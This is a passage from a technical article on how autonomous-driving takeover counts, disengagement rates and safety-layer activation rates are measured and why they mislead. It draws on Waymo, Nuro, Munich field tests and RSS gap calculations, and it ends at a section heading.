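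Adding volunteers narrows the Poisson interval but doesn't remove the sampling bias, so the interval is still centered on the wrong rate. Owners also decide where to switch the system on. An owner who knows that it handles a particular junction badly may drive that stretch by hand, and the website then records neither the difficult miles nor the takeover that might have happened there.

An independent road test fixes the logging problem if the testers choose the route in advance and record every event, but it usually covers far less distance. The same safety driver made every intervention in the San Diego vehicle's 89.9 km of automated driving, so the record is consistent, but it covers only one vehicle on one campus. A single team's test of a Tesla has the same limits. The team's result may differ from the owners' figure because of the route, the software version or what the team counts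 as a necessary takeover.

Chinese developers of driver-assistance systems often advertise miles per intervention (MPI). Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, prefers mean time between failures, which is driving hours divided by the number of failures. MPI is the inverse of an override rate. Mean time between failures is too if a "failure" is an event that required an override, but not if it is an error in one sensor system that another corrected.

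One failure every 100 hours is one every 2,500 miles at 25 mph, but one every 6,000 miles at 60 mph. The number of events also matters, because a company could report 1,000 miles per intervention after one intervention in 1,000 miles or after 100 in 100,000. The first result is compatible with a true average of anything from about 180 to 39,000 miles per intervention, and the second with about 820 to 1,230. A headline figure can't be compared with a rival's without the count, the mileage, the mix of roads and the definition of an intervention.

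### One company over time

The rate is most useful when a company compares a planner with an earlier version on the same roads and under the same rules for drivers. A change in the rate is then more likely to come from the software, and the company's engineers can check this because they know which version was running and where.

Waymo (2019) reported one disengagement every 11,017 miles in 2018, compared with one every 5,595 in 2017. The rate roughly halved, while the company and the state's definition of a disengagement stayed the same. This is reasonable evidence of progress, although an outsider can't confirm that the streets were equally difficult in both years.

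The next year's drop in Waymo's rate, from 0.09 to 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles, is less convincing. Hong and colleagues' totals imply roughly 110 disengagements in each year, so the difference is about 1.3 times its standard error, and chance could easily have produced it.

The intervention rate can change even when the route and driver stay the same. In San Diego, the average distance between interventions fell from 414 metres in summer 2019 to 283 metres in autumn. The totals imply about 175 interventions in summer and 61 in autumn, enough that chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Paz and colleagues attribute it to heavier traffic and more pedestrians as students moved in and classes began.

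The same question arises with Nuro's recent figures from public roads. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog, citing the state's data, reports that Nuro went from 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 to 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025. Its distance per disengagement fell from 2,044 miles to 646, a drop far too large to be due to chance. The planner may have got worse, but Nuro may also have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to be more careful. Nuro's engineers can check each of these explanations, so the count would be a useful warning to them.

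A company could compare the old and new versions more reliably by alternating them on the same routes in the same weeks, without telling the safety drivers which one was active. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halved rate at the usual 5 percent significance level, it would need about 50 takeovers with the old version and 25 with the new. If the old version averages one takeover every 1,000 miles, that takes about 50,000 miles on each version. At Waymo's 2018 rate, it takes about 550,000 miles on each, more than Nuro drove in California in 2024 and 2025 combined.

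## Telling necessary takeovers from unnecessary ones

Testing two versions of a planner on the same streets makes the roads and traffic comparable, but a safety driver still decides when to take over. The driver may take over when the planner would have handled the situation, which is an unnecessary takeover, or fail to take over when intervention was needed, which is a missed one. The count includes unnecessary takeovers but leaves out missed ones.

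### The safety driver as a detector

Signal detection theory is the standard way to analyse how well a person or device tells real threats from harmless ones. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains in an appendix that the theory separates sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart, from the response criterion, the tendency to favour one answer over the other. A driver with poor sensitivity misses more necessary takeovers and also makes more unnecessary ones, while a driver who only becomes more cautious misses fewer necessary takeovers but makes more unnecessary ones.

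Suppose a car meets 10,000 situations and the planner would do something dangerous in 10 of them. The driver takes over in nine of those 10, and also in 20 situations that the planner would have handled safely. The table shows how changing the planner or the driver affects the takeover count.

| | Dangerous situations | Caught | Missed | Unnecessary takeovers | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 29 |
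| Planner makes half as many dangerous errors | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 24.5 |
| More cautious driver | 10 | 9 | 1 | 40 | 49 |
| Less attentive driver | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Halving the planner's dangerous errors lowers the takeover count by only 16 percent. A more cautious driver raises it by 69 percent with the same planner. The less attentive driver produces the lowest count of the four cases, even though that test is by far the most dangerous.

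In practice, a more cautious driver would also catch slightly more dangerous errors. The usual assumption is that the strength of the warning signs follows a bell curve of the same width in safe and dangerous situations. Under that assumption, a driver who doubles the unnecessary takeovers from 20 to 40 will catch about 9.3 of the 10 dangerous errors instead of 9.

For N situations, the expected count is N × [p × h + (1 − p) × f]. Here p is the share of situations in which the planner would be dangerous, h is the share of those in which the driver takes over, and f is the share of the others in which the driver takes over anyway. A better planner lowers p. But even if p fell to zero, this driver would still take over about 20 times, so the count depends more and more on the driver as the planner improves. (The planner has some influence on f as well, since a safe but jerky planner will make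 people nervous.)

Drivers also change their threshold for taking over with the conditions. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a driving simulator and found that participants took over more often on a high-risk drive, with heavy rain, poor visibility and money at stake, than on a low-risk one. The high-risk drive came second and included four slight swerves towards the lane marking, so the difference was probably not due only to the drivers' caution.

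Some takeovers have little to do with danger. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), a study from Porsche, cites recordings of everyday driving in which most driver-initiated takeovers were voluntary adjustments, such as pressing a pedal to change speed in a curve.

But takeovers can still reflect how the system drives. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied ordinary drivers using Level 2 systems. They fitted a model to how people brake after taking over, then used it to simulate one second of human driving during the approach before a takeover. In 1,887 approaches to a vehicle ahead, 308 of which ended in a takeover, drivers were more likely to take over when the system was closing the gap faster than the simulated human. The faster approach was not necessarily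 dangerous, because a planner that brakes later than most people can still stop in time.

### Missed takeovers

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, measured missed takeovers on a test track. Drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes, and then the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) crashed into the object while looking at it, despite reminders to supervise or explicit instructions about the system's limits. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act.

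Professional safety drivers should miss fewer necessary takeovers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo chooses operators with good driving records, trains them in defensive driving and continually monitors them for drowsiness. It gives no figure for missed takeovers.

Victor and colleagues also describe the well-known problem that people pay less attention to automation as it gets better. If the planner in the example improved from 10 dangerous errors to five, but its driver now missed 28 percent of them instead of 10 percent, the expected number of missed takeovers would rise from 1 to 1.4, even though the takeover count would fall to 23.6.

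### The Munich takeovers, one by one

To separate necessary takeovers from unnecessary ones, an investigator has to reconstruct what the planner would have done. Seegert and colleagues did this by expert review. Over four consecutive days in September 2025, their car made 26 rides on a suburban route of up to 9.9 km, with 13 traffic lights, two roundabouts and one left turn across oncoming traffic. It had 30 disengagements in 236 km. Six rides had none, and no ride had more than three. The expert studied the recorded data for each disengagement and assigned it a cause and one of five severity classes. The table applies these classes to the stopped van from the first section.

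| Class | Definition | Example with the van |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety failure | An accident was highly probable without the takeover | The planner never brakes |
| Precautionary | The system misbehaved for a while but would probably have recovered | The planner speeds up for a second, then brakes in time |
| Regulatory violation | The takeover only prevented a breach of traffic law | The planner starts to cross a solid line to pass the van, with nobody near |
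| Operational deadlock | The car stopped safely but could not continue | The planner stops behind the van and stays there |
| False positive | The system was driving safely and legally | The planner was about to brake at 38 metres |

In eight of the 12 perception failures, the system lost track of an object, and in the other four it misread a traffic light. Six of the eight planning failures were the deadlocks behind stationary vehicles. In the other two, another road user hid an approaching vehicle until it was too late.

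Going by the descriptions, about eight events were deadlocks, three were violations, six were false positives and the other 13 belonged to the two most serious classes. The planner caused eight disengagements, only two of which involved a hazard. Two events in 236 km are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 33 km to one every 970 km, so the study provides very little evidence about how often this planner was dangerous.

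Five of the six unnecessary takeovers happened as the car approached an object it had already detected. Seegert and colleagues attribute them to a lack of trust and suggest that the car should show the driver how confident it is. But the driver had good reason to doubt the car, because it lost track of eight objects in the same 236 km.

The 20 percent share of unnecessary takeovers is also uncertain. It is based on six out of 30 takeovers, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 39 percent. Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the severity labels are subjective, that the expert reviewed recordings afterwards without asking the drivers what they had seen, and that using a single fixed route limits how far the results generalise. They recommend adding objective measures, such as the time left before a collision, and short notes made at the moment of each takeover.

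The expert also reviewed only the scenes that led to a disengagement, so the study doesn't estimate how often the driver should have taken over but didn't. The car passed 312 of 316 traffic lights without a disengagement, which the study reports as a success rate of 98.7 percent. If the car had run a red light and the driver had failed to react, that light would have counted as a success.

### Replaying a takeover without the driver

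A company with enough data can use counterfactual replay, which simulates the seconds after a takeover as if the driver had not intervened. Waymo's *Disengagement Report* (2016) describes an early version. Waymo's simulator predicted what the car and nearby road users would have done, and could create thousands of variations with different timings, speeds and angles. The company's cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, and it used replay to help decide which driver takeovers mattered for safety. It reported 124 disengagements to California for 2016.

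Separating the types of event also made Waymo's improvement look smaller. Its reported rate fell by 75 percent in a year, from 0.80 to 0.20 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Most of that drop came from failures that the system detected itself, such as a broken wire or an odd sensor reading, which fell from 0.64 to 0.07. Takeovers that safety required fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. Those two rates are based on roughly 70 and 80 takeovers, so chance could explain the difference between them.

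Schwall and colleagues describe the later procedure in more detail:

1. The simulator starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, and runs the software version that was driving at the time on the recorded sensor data.
2. It compares the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of other road users. If the paths never overlap, the event counts as no contact.
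3. If they do overlap, a model of human collision avoidance replaces the other road user's recorded movement. The model brakes or swerves after a response time, within human limits.
4. If there is still contact, analysts grade its severity by what the car hit, how fast and at what angle.

Schwall and colleagues applied this method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with safety drivers in the Phoenix area in 2019. More than 99.9 percent of disengagements led to no simulated contact. The other 29 did. In 27 of them, the contact happened only in simulation. In the other two, the car had a real collision after the takeover, which would have been somewhat worse without it. Schwall and colleagues expected no injury in 16 of the 29 simulated contacts and at least a 10 percent chance of a minor injury in the other 13, five of which were severe enough to set off an airbag.

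The disengagement rate depends heavily on which events are counted. If 27 is less than 0.1 percent of the disengagements, there were more than 27,000 of them, or at least one every 226 miles. Counting only the 27 gives one every 226,000 miles. Waymo reported about one every 13,000 miles in California for the same year, under the state's definition. The roads were different, but most of the gap between these figures must come from the definitions.

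### What the other road users would have done

The simulator can run the planner's real software, but it can only estimate how people would have responded. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo car that slows for a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and resumes speed, so the driver behind never needs to brake. In the replay, the Waymo car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind hits it. A real driver would probably have braked, which is why the third step is needed.

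That step corrects false collisions, but the procedure has no similar check for collisions the simulation misses. Suppose the pedestrian stayed on the sidewalk only because the car sped up. If the planner had slowed down, the pedestrian might have thought the car was yielding and started to cross. In the recording, the pedestrian never leaves the sidewalk, so the paths don't overlap and the simulator never runs a model of what the pedestrian might have done.

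The models also rely on assumptions about how individuals react. In one simulated collision, a car drove the wrong way in the Waymo car's lane at night. The simulated Waymo car stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 mph because Schwall and colleagues assumed that its driver was too impaired or tired to react. That assumption is plausible, but an alert driver might have swerved, and the event would then not have appeared in the results. Each of the published simulations uses a single response, and Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the results could be wrong in either direction.

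*DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of robotaxi disengagements in Beijing and Guangzhou, describes a dilemma in replaying takeovers in simulation. Road users who only repeat their recorded movements can't react when the car behaves differently, but if they can react, they may no longer do what caused the takeover, such as rushing across a junction on a bicycle.

More realistic simulators help, but they are hard to check because the events they simulate never happened, so there is no recording to compare them with. *ReactDrive* (2026), which presents a learned traffic simulator, therefore relies on human judges, who preferred its road users' reactions in 96 percent of comparisons. This is evidence that the reactions look plausible, but not that real people would have reacted that way.

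Driverless operation is a better check because nobody is there to intervene. Schwall and colleagues count 46 real and simulated contacts in the 6.1 million supervised miles. At that rate, the 65,000 miles that Waymo's cars drove without a safety driver should have produced about 0.5 contacts, and there was one. That result is consistent with the predicted rate, but also with a true rate several times higher.

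### A pedestrian missed by one inch

Someone also has to decide which simulated outcomes make a takeover count. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety engineer, imagines a company that counts a takeover only if the replay ends in a collision. In his example, a safety driver takes over because the car is going to pass close to a pedestrian. The company can reasonably leave the event out if the replay shows a gap of 10 or 20 feet, but under this rule it would also leave out a gap of one inch, where the planner has plainly done something dangerous.

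The rule also draws a finer distinction than the simulation can support. Suppose the error in the simulated gap has a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, an invented but fairly generous figure. The chance that the car would really have hit the pedestrian is then about 47 percent if the simulated gap is one inch (2.5 centimetres), and practically zero if it is 10 feet. The rule records both cases as "no contact", which discards most of the replay's information about risk.

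A company could instead add up the estimated probability of a collision for each takeover. The one-inch case would contribute 0.47. Running thousands of variations, as Waymo described in 2016, is one way to estimate these probabilities, and Schwall and colleagues mention probabilistic outcomes as a possible improvement. Their published figures cover only contacts, although they say Waymo also looks for near misses internally.

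The result of replaying a takeover in simulation also depends on whether the simulated car includes its safety layer. Suppose the planner never brakes for a van and the safety driver takes over. A replay of the whole car may show the safety layer stopping it five metres short, while a replay of the planner alone shows a crash at full speed. The first replay is the right one for judging whether the car was safe, but by that measure the takeover would count as unnecessary even though the planner had failed completely.

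### Choosing the severity classes

A scheme with several classes avoids having to draw a single line. Brad Templeton's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (2022) proposes eight:

- a dangerous act that leads to contact in simulation, graded by severity
- a dangerous act that breaks the rules of the road without contact
- a software fault that would have led to either of these
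- excessive caution that blocks traffic
- excessive caution that doesn't
- a manoeuvre the car can't perform and so doesn't attempt
- a misplaced concern by the safety driver
- a break or the start of a new trip

Compared with the Munich scheme, this list separates a hesitant car that holds up traffic from one that bothers nobody, and it grades collisions. But it has no obvious place for a near miss that breaks no rule, so the one-inch case could go unclassified. Templeton's earlier list, in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, handles that case better. Its six classes include one for dangerous behaviour after which nothing would have happened, such as drifting out of a lane when nobody is there, and another for tricky situations that are another driver's fault. The second of these helps assign blame, but it could hide a planner that often fails to avoid other people's mistakes.

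None of these schemes specifies how to weight the classes against each other. A company that wants a single number has to decide how many deadlocks are as bad as one probable collision. A city worried about blocked fire engines might choose a very different ratio from an insurer.

### How much sorting helps, and what it costs

In the 10,000-situation example, perfect sorting would leave nine necessary takeovers, and halving the planner's dangerous errors would halve that count to 4.5. Without sorting, the count would fall from 29 to 24.5. Detecting that drop with the same reliability as in the earlier comparison of software versions would take about 600 takeovers with the old version, and about four times as many miles as detecting the drop from 9 to 4.5.

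Sorting takeovers is useful even when reviewers make some mistakes. If they mislabel 10 percent of the necessary takeovers and 10 percent of the unnecessary ones, the sorted count falls from 10.1 to about 6.1 when the planner improves. This is a 40 percent drop, compared with 16 percent for the raw count.

However, sorting does not reveal missed takeovers. With the less attentive driver, the sorted count falls from nine to five, so the planner appears to have improved by almost half even though it has not changed. Reviewers can find missed takeovers only by checking driving in which nobody intervened. In the original example, there is one among 9,971 uneventful situations, and a reviewer choosing at random would have to check about half of them for an even chance of finding it. Automatic filters, such as the hard-braking threshold that California adopted in 2026, can narrow the search, but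 that threshold would miss a car that runs a red light at a steady speed.

Overrides have the advantage of being more common than crashes, but they lose much of it when only those that lead to a simulated crash are counted. Waymo's procedure reduced more than 27,000 disengagements to 29 simulated contacts, none of them in the two most severe classes. Schwall and colleagues say that 6.1 million miles are enough to detect moderate to large changes in the rate of minor contacts, but not to draw meaningful conclusions about severe ones.

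Sorting takeovers takes considerable work. Wang and Zhou began with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. Software rules flagged turns, lane changes and stops at lights or signs, and reviewers then checked the full video and vehicle data. This left 6,206 takeovers, or 38 percent. The screening removed only planned manoeuvres and unclear cases, and did not establish whether the remaining takeovers were necessary. Replay is more demanding still, because it requires the planner's software, the sensor recordings and a model of human behaviour, and Waymo's behaviour model is proprietary.

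Automation can reduce the labour. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the situations a planner had met before, then used it to detect road users whose movements were very unlikely given that history. If there are none, their system classifies the takeover as casual. It did so for 92.5 percent of 2,400 test frames, but these came from ordinary driving that they assumed to be harmless, so the test included no real unnecessary takeovers. The method also checks only other road users' behaviour, so if the planner pulls out in front of a car that is driving normally, the system may well misclassify the takeover as casual.

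When a company sorts its takeovers, outsiders must rely on the company's judgement instead of the safety driver's. Templeton suspected that companies reporting more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were already trying to isolate the takeovers that mattered for safety, while others were not. He warned that without audits it would be hard to make sure everyone measured the same way, even with his eight classes. An auditor would need the recordings and the simulator as well as the labels, because a small change in another driver's assumed reaction time can move an event from one class to another.

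## How often a software safety layer steps in, and what that depends on

A safety layer applies the same rule to every command, so its intervention count doesn't vary with fatigue or nerves, as a safety driver's does. Engineers can also read in the code what triggers it, instead of inferring the trigger from a person's actions. But people chose the rule and its settings, and a different choice can change the count greatly.

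### The share of commands outside the safe set

The commands that a safety layer (also called a shield, filter or safeguard) allows in a given state make up its safe set. Strong acceleration belongs to the set on an empty road, but not ten metres behind a truck. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, define the activation rate as an average over states:

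activation rate = E[1(π(x) ∉ S(x))]

Here x is a state the car reaches, π(x) is the planner's command in that state, and S(x) is the safe set for that state. The function 1(·) equals 1 when the command lies outside the safe set and 0 otherwise, so the average is the expected share of commands that the layer changes.

The average covers the states the car reaches with the layer running. Each activation changes where the car goes next, so the log includes many states the planner would never have reached alone. In the stopped-van example, the planner that never brakes would crash on its own, but with the layer it can drive for an hour and record an activation rate of 0.06 percent. The rate describes the planner and the layer together, so measuring how safe the planner is by itself requires a test with the layer off.

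The safe set also depends on how the layer handles uncertainty. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an action that leads to an unsafe state with a probability somewhere between 10 and 30 percent, when the highest acceptable risk is 20 percent. A cautious layer uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic layer uses the lower one and allows it. The paper's layer estimates these probabilities from experience, so its intervals narrow as data accumulate. If the interval narrowed to 10–18 percent, even the cautious layer would allow the action, and the activation rate could fall without any change in the planner.

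### How large a gap the layer requires

Car-following shows how much the settings matter. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for driving carefully enough not to cause a crash. The rule against hitting the car in front assumes that this car suddenly brakes hard. The self-driving car behind it takes some time to react, may even be accelerating during that time, and then brakes to a stop. The minimum safe gap is:

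d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_own) − v_f² / (2 b_lead)

The rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car accelerates at no more than a during the reaction time ρ, then brakes at b_own or harder. The front car brakes no harder than b_lead. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The table shows the gap under two assumptions about the rear car's braking.

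| Part of the formula | Own braking 4 m/s² | Own braking 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the current speed during the reaction time | 10.00 m | 10.00 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating during that time | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Distance to brake from 21 m/s to a stop | 55.13 m | 36.75 m |
| Minus the front car's braking distance | −25.00 m | −25.00 m |
| Required gap | 40.38 m | 22.00 m |

Whether a planner that follows at 30 metres is too close depends on the braking rate the safety layer assumes, with the threshold at about 4.9 m/s². An engineer who moves the setting across that value can change the safety layer from activating constantly to never activating, on the same road and in the same traffic.

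Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters trade safety against usefulness, and argue that regulators should help set them. If the layer assumed that the front car could stop instantly, it would no longer subtract that car's stopping distance, and the required gap would rise to 65 metres at the weaker braking. They consider this too defensive for normal traffic. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) similarly argues that a car that allowed for race cars' brakes would have to keep that distance from every car.

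Engineers can also choose settings to match local habits. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) analyses recorded traffic on German highways. It sets the car's own braking at 6 m/s² so that the gap roughly matches a German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres. With its other settings, a reaction time of 0.6 seconds and an acceleration of 5 m/s², the formula gives about 48 metres at 100 km/h, where the rule of thumb gives 50. At 72 km/h it gives 32 metres, so a safety layer with these settings would also override the planner that follows at 30 metres, even though it is set for the stronger brakes.

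Sensor errors can trigger the layer too. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that RSS needs correct measurements as well as correct physics. In the worked example, underestimating the front car's speed by 1 m/s raises the required gap by 2.4 metres. A planner that keeps two metres more than the minimum would then trigger the layer, even though its gap was large enough.

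### Counting activations and measuring corrections

A safety layer does not necessarily change every command from a planner that always tries to follow too closely. Suppose the layer requires a gap of 40 metres to the car ahead, and the planner keeps trying to reduce it to 30 metres by accelerating at 1 m/s². The layer keeps the gap at about 40 metres, and what gets logged depends on how it corrects the command.

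One design replaces the planner's command with braking at 4 m/s². To keep a constant average speed, the car has to accelerate at 1 m/s² for four fifths of the time and brake for the other fifth, so the layer changes 20 percent of commands. Another design, called action projection, makes the smallest change that is safe. It has to cut the acceleration from 1 m/s² to zero in every command. The table assumes ten commands a second and ignores reaction times.

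| | Layer that brakes | Layer that makes the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of commands changed | 20% | 100% |
| Separate activations per hour | 7,200 | 1 |
| Average correction | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Average squared correction | 5 | 1 |

Both columns use the same planner and required gap. Compared with the other layer, the braking layer steps in on one-fifth the share of commands but activates 7,200 times as often. The average correction is equal because both layers must cancel the same unwanted acceleration. Squaring the corrections gives large ones more weight, so the squared measure is higher for the jerkier ride.

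Real systems also produce rapid strings of short activations, which engineers call chattering. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) describes a cycle in which the controller heads for the boundary, the layer pushes it back, and the controller heads for the boundary again. In the paper's experiments with a small drone, a layer that minimised only the next correction let the drone swing by an average of 16.3 centimetres near the boundary. Minimising corrections over the next ten steps reduced the swing to 3.6 centimetres. The number of separate activations logged could fall greatly after such a change, even with the same controller.

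Correction size can also show differences between planners that don't appear in how the car moves. The safety layer maps many unsafe commands to the same safe one, a problem that Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. If one planner outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² and another outputs 3 m/s², and the layer reduces both to zero, the two cars move identically and each planner has one changed command. The squared corrections, however, are 1 and 9. Developers sometimes use the squared correction as a penalty in training.

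### Why a late layer steps in rarely and harshly

A layer that waits until the last safe moment gives the planner the most time to solve the problem itself. It therefore overrides planners less often, but it must brake hard when it does because little distance is left. The table uses the van example again, with the car travelling at 14 m/s and the planner failing to brake. Each layer waits until the braking in the second column is just enough to stop the car 5 metres short of the van.

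| Trigger distance | Braking needed | Commands changed | Sum of squared corrections | Overrides a planner that starts braking at 25 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 m | 3 m/s² | 47 | 420 | Yes |
| 21 m | 6 m/s² | 23 | 840 | No |
| 17 m | 8 m/s² | 18 | 1,120 | No |

The earliest layer changes the most commands and also overrides a planner that would have stopped in time by braking at 4.9 m/s² from 25 metres. The latest layer has the lowest rate by either measure, but also the roughest stops and the least room for error. If the road is slippery and the layer that triggers at 21 metres gets only 4 m/s² of braking instead of 6, the car will hit the van at about 5 m/s.

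Cao, Zhao and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the trigger in their 2026 experiments on learned controllers. A larger safety margin made the layer step in earlier and the system behave more conservatively, while a smaller one allowed bolder exploration but more safety violations. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), a study of AI-assisted motorsport, drivers whose safety layer intervened abruptly reported a less smooth drive in the second session than in the first.

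Keeping each correction small doesn't necessarily keep the total small. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) trained a layer to estimate how much later correction a command would make necessary. The layer can step in even when the current command is safe, if a small change now avoids a large one later. In simulated flights past two obstacles, from 100 starting points not used for training or tuning, the total squared correction was about 50 percent lower on average than with a conventional layer. This layer could well activate more often than the conventional one, because it also steps in when the safety condition alone doesn't require it.

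The smallest correction may not be the safest. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) reports that corrections close to the robot's original command could leave its load near the hazard, while retreating moved the load away. Safety layers that retreated left considerably less hazard than those that made the smallest change, with no measurable loss of task success.

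Simply counting activations makes little sense for some early layers. Cao, Zhao and colleagues designed one that blends the planner's command with a safe command, and gives the safe command more weight as the margin shrinks. Halfway to the boundary, that weight is 38 percent at one setting of their formula and less than 1 percent at another. The layer changes the command slightly almost everywhere, so nearly every command could count as an activation under the formal definition. The average weight is more informative, and they used it to track how much their controllers relied on the safe command.

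### Changing the layer under the same planner

The clearest evidence that the count depends on the layer comes from Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated a three-lane highway full of aggressive drivers and tested two planners, one that only followed the car ahead and one that also changed lanes. They paired each planner with conventional layers, which assume the worst about other drivers, and with a new layer that takes the planner into account. Each combination ran for 15,000 rounds of up to 30 seconds, or about 7,200 km.

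The new layer simulates what is likely to happen if the planner stays in control, then looks for safer alternatives. It steps in only if an alternative is better by a set amount and the gap is below the RSS minimum. A short gap alone is no longer enough, because the planner may be about to correct it.

| Planner and available manoeuvres | Interventions per 1,000 km, old layer to new | Collisions, old layer to new |
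|---|---|---|
| Car-following; the layer can brake | 92.6 to 58.3 | 61 to 54 |
| Car-following; the layer can brake or change lanes | 96.3 to 51.0 | 66 to 43 |
| Lane-changing; the layer can brake or change lanes | 167.7 to 80.5 | 106 to 78 |

With the new safety layer, interventions fell by 37, 47 and 52 percent, even though the planners were unchanged. Average speed rose by about 5 percent in each comparison. Collisions also fell, from 61 to 54, which suggests that the new layer was not simply allowing more dangerous driving, though the drop could easily be chance.

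The kind of intervention also changed. With the car-following planner, the layer that could change lanes made 28 hard stops instead of 687, and about 340 lane changes instead of six. Combining braking and lane changes into one rate hides this change, which matters because a sudden lane change and a hard stop pose different risks to nearby cars.

These rates come from traffic that Cao, Xu and colleagues deliberately made dangerous. They reweighted the collision results to estimate rates in ordinary driving but did not do the same for interventions, so the figure of 50 interventions per 1,000 km is not an estimate for real highways. The comparison between layers is sounder because both faced the same starting traffic.

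### More activations with equal or better performance

Stolz and colleagues trained five controllers to steer a simple simulated vehicle past ten obstacles to a goal, with a safety layer that kept the distance to each obstacle greater than the braking distance. They then varied the vehicle's mass, braking force and acceleration force, and ran each controller 100 times per setting.

In an experiment that weakened the brakes without updating the safety layer, the vehicle crashed because the layer still used the old stopping distance. Updating the layer eliminated the collisions but made it step in more often. At a given speed, braking distance is proportional to mass divided by braking force, so halving the force doubles the distance the layer requires. The extra activations came from correcting a dangerously short stopping distance, with no change to the controller.

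When the vehicle was lighter or could accelerate harder, the safety layer activated more often, but task performance was similar or better. Both changes let the vehicle gain speed faster, which probably helped it reach the goal but also brought it to the layer's limits more often. Stolz and colleagues interpret a high activation rate as a mismatch between controller and layer, and found that a threshold on the median reward identified poor performance more reliably than the rate did. They recommend combining several measures, because a learned controller can also earn a high reward in unintended ways. The system was much simpler than a car in traffic, so the result shows that activations can increase without performance getting worse, but not how often this happens on the road.

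They cite Markgraf and colleagues as finding the same thing. Markgraf's team trained controllers for several tasks with a layer that replaced each unsafe command with the nearest safe one. The table gives average results for three controllers per task, trained with the same learning algorithm but different ways of accounting for the layer. The return is the task score, and values closer to zero are better.

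| Task | Few activations | More activations | Most activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 0 (return −45.5) | 0.01 (return −11.5) | 16.5 (return −7.5) |
| Stabilising a drone | 45.9 (return −42.8) | 194.2 (return −49.4) | 199.7 (return −66.3) |
| Managing a building's energy | 0 (return −20.9) | 15.1 (return −12.7) | 23.0 (return −26.5) |

For the drone, controllers with fewer activations performed better, as they should if the activation rate is to serve as a score. For the pendulum, the controller with no activations performed worst, and another with almost none performed far better. In the energy task, the best controller had a middling number of activations. Results varied widely between runs, particularly for the pendulum, so small differences mean little. Even so, no single rule for converting activations into performance fits all three tasks.

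The intervention rate can stay high while the planner is still learning if the planner and the safety layer have different targets. Cao, Zhao and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a fallback that always steered the cart back to the centre. When the controller's target was 10 or 20 centimetres off centre, activations fell at first but levelled off after about 20,000 training steps. The researchers attribute this partly to abrupt corrections that disrupted learning. But the controller and the fallback also had different targets, and more training could not change that.

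### What the activation rate is good for

The intervention rate is useful to engineers because it measures how often the planner and the safety layer disagree. If the planner follows the car ahead at 30 metres and the layer requires 40, the layer will step in repeatedly in steady traffic, each time at about the same gap. An engineer who plots the gap, the planner's command and the layer's correction can quickly find the conflicting braking assumptions. The remedy might be to change the planner, the layer or both, depending on how hard the car can brake on that road.

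A sudden rise in interventions can also reveal a fault in a new software version. The layer's trigger doesn't vary from day to day, so a company can compare the old and new planners by running both through the same simulated traffic with the same layer. If the update also changes the layer, testing each planner with each layer will help separate the two effects.

Activations are common enough to make such comparisons fairly precise. With the conventional braking layer, Cao, Xu and colleagues recorded 666 interventions and 61 collisions over the same distance. If the events were independent, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 8 percent for the intervention rate and 25 percent for the collision rate. Chattering reduces this advantage, because a hundred activations in one minute behind one truck give an engineer little more information than the first few.

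Individual interventions are often more useful than the total count. Because a safety layer checks every command, reviewers can use its log to find missed takeovers instead of searching for them at random. Engineers can rank these scenes by correction size or by the time left before impact, replay the worst ones and add them to the planner's tests. They will need other ways to find failures the layer's rules don't cover, such as deadlocks behind parked vehicles.

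## Whether few overrides show a competent planner

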